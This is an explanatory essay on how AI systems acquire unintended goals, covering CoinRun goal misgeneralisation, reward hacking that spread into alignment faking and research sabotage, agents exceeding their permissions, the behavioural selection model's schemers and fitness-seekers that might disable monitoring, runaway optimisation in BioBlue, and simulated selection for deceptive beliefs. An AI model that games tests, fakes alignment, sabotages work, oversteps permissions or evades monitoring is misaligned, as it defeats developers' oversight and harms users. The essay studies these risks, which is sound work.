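CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin gave a reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

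This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its abilities would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for some goal and that it is following a fixed routine. In a test on a small grid, their method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went to where the goal used to be, and 7% when it got stuck.

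The CoinRun agents could have learned to go right or to go to the wall, since both led to the coin in training. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. The network also has a critic, which predicts future reward and which training uses to improve the agent's choices. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the agent went right, although the reward was for coins and the critic gave high values to positions near the wall. Similarly, natural selection can favor getting energy while the reward signal responds to sweetness and a child wants ice cream.

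In another experiment, an agent learned to collect keys and open chests in a maze, and only opening chests was rewarded. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test, the ratio was reversed. With eight keys and four chests, for example, half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Of these experiments, this one is the closest parallel to an animal that wants food for its own sake. Keys were a means to the reward, and the agent came across them more often than the reward itself.

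The agents' preferences can also come from something other than the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer colour to shape. The preference must have come from how the network learns. Colour may be easier for it to detect, for example.

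More varied training often corrects misgeneralisation. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it, although an agent that ignored every coin in those levels would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere. Variation helped less in the maze, where the reward was a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. Agents kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large. The agent in the paper *CoinRun* (2023) kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward there, and reportedly learned to go for the coin.

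These remedies all depend on knowing, or finding out, which situations separate the intended goal from the others. The designers of these games knew because they had built the ambiguity in. The experiments prove the weak conclusion of the evolutionary argument, that a correct reward function does not guarantee the intended objective. They can't show how often the same thing happens in larger systems. Langosco and colleagues also point out that they did not test whether their agents plan, so "wanting keys" may mean little more than a tendency to move towards them.

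### Cheating that spread

In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the agents scored badly once the coin moved. Developers of language models often have the opposite problem, reward hacking, in which a system scores well by doing something they didn't intend. For example, a model might make a program's tests report success without fixing the program. If training rewards this, the model might learn only a narrow trick, or it might change in other ways too.

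For *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave a model information about ways to cheat. They then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks, in which cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code, although the training had never rewarded any of these behaviours. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

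When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. The scoring rule and the rewarded behaviour were the same with or without these instructions, so neither is enough to predict what a model will learn.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* suggests a possible reason. A language model first learns to predict text by many writers, and so learns to simulate many kinds of character. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. On this theory, each rewarded action is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

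Suppose the model initially gives a 5% probability to the Assistant being dishonest. Dishonest characters cheat without permission 60% of the time, and honest ones 1% of the time. If training rewards one such cheat, the probability of dishonesty rises to

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 76%.

If the instructions allow cheating, honest characters might cheat 90% of the time and dishonest ones 95%. The same cheat then leaves the probability that the character is dishonest at about 5%, because both kinds cheat almost equally often. These numbers are invented, and a network need not calculate anything like them, but they illustrate how one sentence of instructions could make such a difference. Anthropic presents the theory as a way to explain several observations about AI systems, and doesn't claim to have originated it. It is also unsure whether later training adds goals that don't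 belong to any character. Developers greatly increased such training during 2025, so the theory may describe newer systems less well.

Changing the instructions may also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model might then pass ordinary tests and misbehave only in contexts that resemble those in which it learned to cheat. Good behaviour in a few kinds of test is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has changed the learned objective. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so they showed that cheating can spread, but not how often it does so in normal training.

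Language models also overstep limits when nobody has deliberately trained them to. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 648 tasks that an agent can complete either within its permissions or by an easier, unauthorised shortcut. In 25,207 runs with 13 models, more capable models exceeded their permissions more often, and the most capable did so at rates of 43% to 61%. The most common violation was collecting more data than allowed, early in the task. In 86% of cases, at least one run completed the task without a violation, so the tasks rarely forced agents to break the rules.

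The experiment records only what agents did, so it can't establish why they did it. Training plausibly selected for finishing the task over respecting permission, since developers can usually score a finished task more easily than restraint. But an agent might value the result more than the rule, lose track of the rule, or have learned from human text that people often gather more information than they strictly need. Motives are just as hard to establish outside the laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored.

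### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a general way to think about such motives. In this model, training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to well-scored behaviour. To predict a system's motives, one asks which patterns would lead to behaviour in training that preserves those patterns' influence on the finished system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen's follow-up, gives three main answers.

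A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A "schemer" has some other long-term goal, and scores well to gain the power to pursue it later. A "kludge" has a collection of proxy objectives that happened to produce high scores, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user. All three will cheat on a programming test if cheating raises the score, but they behave differently once in use. Given the chance, a schemer might disable its monitoring, and a capable fitness-seeker might take control of whatever determines its reward. A kludge would probably go on making tests pass and flattering people, and would be less likely to carry out a plan unlike anything in its training.

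If all three score equally well, training can't favour one over another, so the outcome depends on which motives the network was likely to form in the first place. Mallen and Shlegeris call these tendencies priors. In the maze with the yellow gem, the prior favoured colour. For a language model, it may favour the kinds of character common in human text, or motives that are simple to represent.

A small advantage in training can eventually outweigh a prior. Suppose fitness-seeking starts with a weight of 1 against 999 for a kludge, and the ratio of its weight to the kludge's grows by 2% in each round of training because it finds a few opportunities for reward that the kludge misses. The two weights are equal after about 349 rounds, since 1.02³⁴⁹ is roughly 1,000. If the two score the same, the ratio is still 1 to 999 after a million rounds. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often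 training includes situations in which the kludge's proxies fail.

The kludge, a collection of proxy objectives, is the motive most like an animal's. Natural selection also produced such collections, and it couldn't distinguish between animals that behaved alike for different reasons. Mallen compares the kludge to human motives. Our ancestors' environment favoured curiosity, a taste for risk, the pursuit of status and the desire for children, each in at least some individuals. These motives now lead people to live very different lives.

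But the priors may differ greatly, because a language model, unlike an early human, can read about what it is being selected for. This makes fitness-seekers and schemers easier to form than their biological counterparts would have been, but it also makes the intended objective easier to form. The behavioural selection model alone can't determine which effect is larger.

To tell these motives apart, one would have to test a system in situations where they lead to different choices, without it realising that it is being tested. Mallen also thinks the model leaves out the system's own reflection on what it wants, which may be the dominant cause of AI motives. He adds that much of human motivation comes from cultural evolution, and expects something similar in AI systems once they can remember more and learn from one another. He thinks they are not yet stable enough over long periods for this.

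### Whether language models respect goals that can be satisfied

Hunger stops when an animal has eaten enough, and many of its other wants also have an ideal level. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could pursue such goals. The models received rules, a full history of earlier steps and a separate score for each objective, then chose a number at every step. Each model completed ten trials of 100 steps.

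In the simplest task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target. Random events changed the quantity by between −5 and +3 at each step, so it fell by 1 on average and the model needed to add about 1. Each unit added earned one point, but if the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of deviation. Letting the quantity rise to 10 above the target would therefore gain ten points once, while a single step at 11 above would lose 110. Both models mostly handled this well.

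The models did much worse with two such quantities, even though the two were independent. A model often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then pushed one quantity far past its target. One model began to add more at each step than at the last. An agent that added 1, then 2, then 3 and so on would be about 190 above the target after 20 steps. It would then lose 1,900 points per step to earn 20 by adding.

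Another task involved two goods with diminishing returns. The model started with totals of 110 and 120 and could collect ten units per step in any combination. Its reward for each good was the increase in the logarithm (to base 1.01) of that good's total. If it ended with 615 of each, it would earn about 337 points over the whole trial. If it collected only the first good, it would earn 232, and by the end it would also lose nearly 500 points a step for imbalance. Both models nevertheless often concentrated on a single good. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models did much better when the instructions mentioned the need for balance, but still failed occasionally.

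In one task, an agent managing a renewable resource could harvest five units per step indefinitely, but if it took everything at each step, it would get only one unit per step. One model harvested too much, though it never exhausted the supply, and the other harvested too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to those of a runaway optimiser, a hypothetical AI system that maximises one quantity at the expense of everything else. The comparison fits the models' actions better than it fits any objective we can infer, since a system maximising the scores would have stopped when the excess lost it points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider an explanation they call self-imitation, in which the models continue a pattern in their own history. After several steps in which the numbers rise, the likeliest next number in such a text is a higher one. They also suggest that training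 may have combined separate objectives linearly, so that a large enough gain in one could always make up for a loss in another.

A later experiment suggests that a model's history can strongly affect whether it keeps to its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language models managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit. Most recent models kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when their history contained the actions of a weaker model that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. This is hard to reconcile with a single fixed utility function.

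The tests in *BioBlue* are small, and their models are old by the standards of 2026. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also identified many failures by reading the logs, because the failures began at different times and affected different objectives, so averaging over trials would have hidden them. Reading logs is a reasonable way to find patterns but a poor way to measure how common they are. The tests measure whether a model can recognize when it has enough, but they don't directly test bounded utility, because the score for keeping a quantity on target has a maximum but no lower limit, and the logarithmic reward has no upper limit.

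Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that if an AI system acquires unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, its developers should satisfy them, so that the system has less reason to escape their control. It compares such preferences to hunger, which selection made strong but which is now fairly easy to satisfy. The proposal depends on the preference having a limit. A system that wanted high scores but was content with a thousand would be safer to satisfy than one whose reference point rose each time, as it does for Rayo and Becker's gatherer. The tests in *BioBlue* give some reason to check that a system's preference has a limit before relying on it.

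### Selection among AI systems

Natural selection could also apply to AI systems literally, if some kinds spread and others disappear. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this is already happening. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. He argues that AI systems meet these conditions because they differ, companies build new versions from old ones, and the more successful versions replace the rest. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that are deceptive and seek power, because companies and armies that refuse to use such systems will lose to those that do.

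In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dogs do too, and breeders have made dogs friendly. They argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, and that the usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. People currently control the reproduction of AI systems, since developers decide which ones to build and release. Developers also redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lines of descent and makes the process less like biological evolution, in which small inherited changes accumulate.

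Competition doesn't necessarily make products dangerous either. In his summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry points out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. He argues that even rival states have no use for a weapon that turns on its makers. But he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they competed and reproduced without human control.

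The aviation example works because everyone can see a crash. A buyer who wants an honest AI system can only choose one that seems honest, and a system with other motives may seem just as honest until the stakes are high. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that breeders "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on the whole organism. He also notes that domestication is somewhat superficial, since dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. So developers can select which systems get reproduced, but the traits they get depend on how well they can measure the ones they want.

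Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates selection by imperfect measurement. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value to the world and a score on the developers' test. Models with better test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well on the test but has negative true value.

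If the two numbers have a correlation of ρ, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

If beliefs' test scores are uncorrelated with their true value, 25% of beliefs are deceptive, meaning that they do well on the test but are harmful. With a correlation of 0.8, the share is about 10%. Since half of all beliefs do well on the test, about a fifth of those are harmful even at 0.8. Selection then removes mostly the beliefs that do badly, so the harmful ones that pass remain. The share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to an average of 35% with no correlation, and was zero with a perfect correlation.

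The accuracy of the developers' test affected the final true value much more than the strength of selection did. In Eicher's formula, a model's chance of being copied is proportional to e^(*βF*), where *F* is its test score and *β* is the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.1 times as likely to be copied when *β* is 1, and 4.5 times as likely when *β* is 15. In the basic simulation, stronger selection mainly brought the population to its final state sooner. When mutations continually supplied new beliefs, stronger selection also raised the final test scores considerably, while average true value fell slightly.

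Eicher then tried to improve the tests. Making the evaluators gradually more accurate reduced deceptive beliefs but also lowered test scores, which Eicher regards as economically destructive. But a more accurate test should give lower scores to models that had been passing for bad reasons. Changing only the questions, to target common deceptive beliefs, lowered true value. Combining both measures with mutation worked best. It raised true value and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by about 9 percentage points without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary.

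The simulation contains no trained AI systems. Its beliefs act independently, their effects simply add up, and a harmful belief never causes a disaster that would make developers withdraw the model. These assumptions make the numbers a poor forecast, though the basic effect follows from selecting on any imperfect measure. "Deceptive" is also too strong a word for beliefs that just happen to pass a test. No model in the simulation can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, though that ability is what would make a schemer hard to select against.
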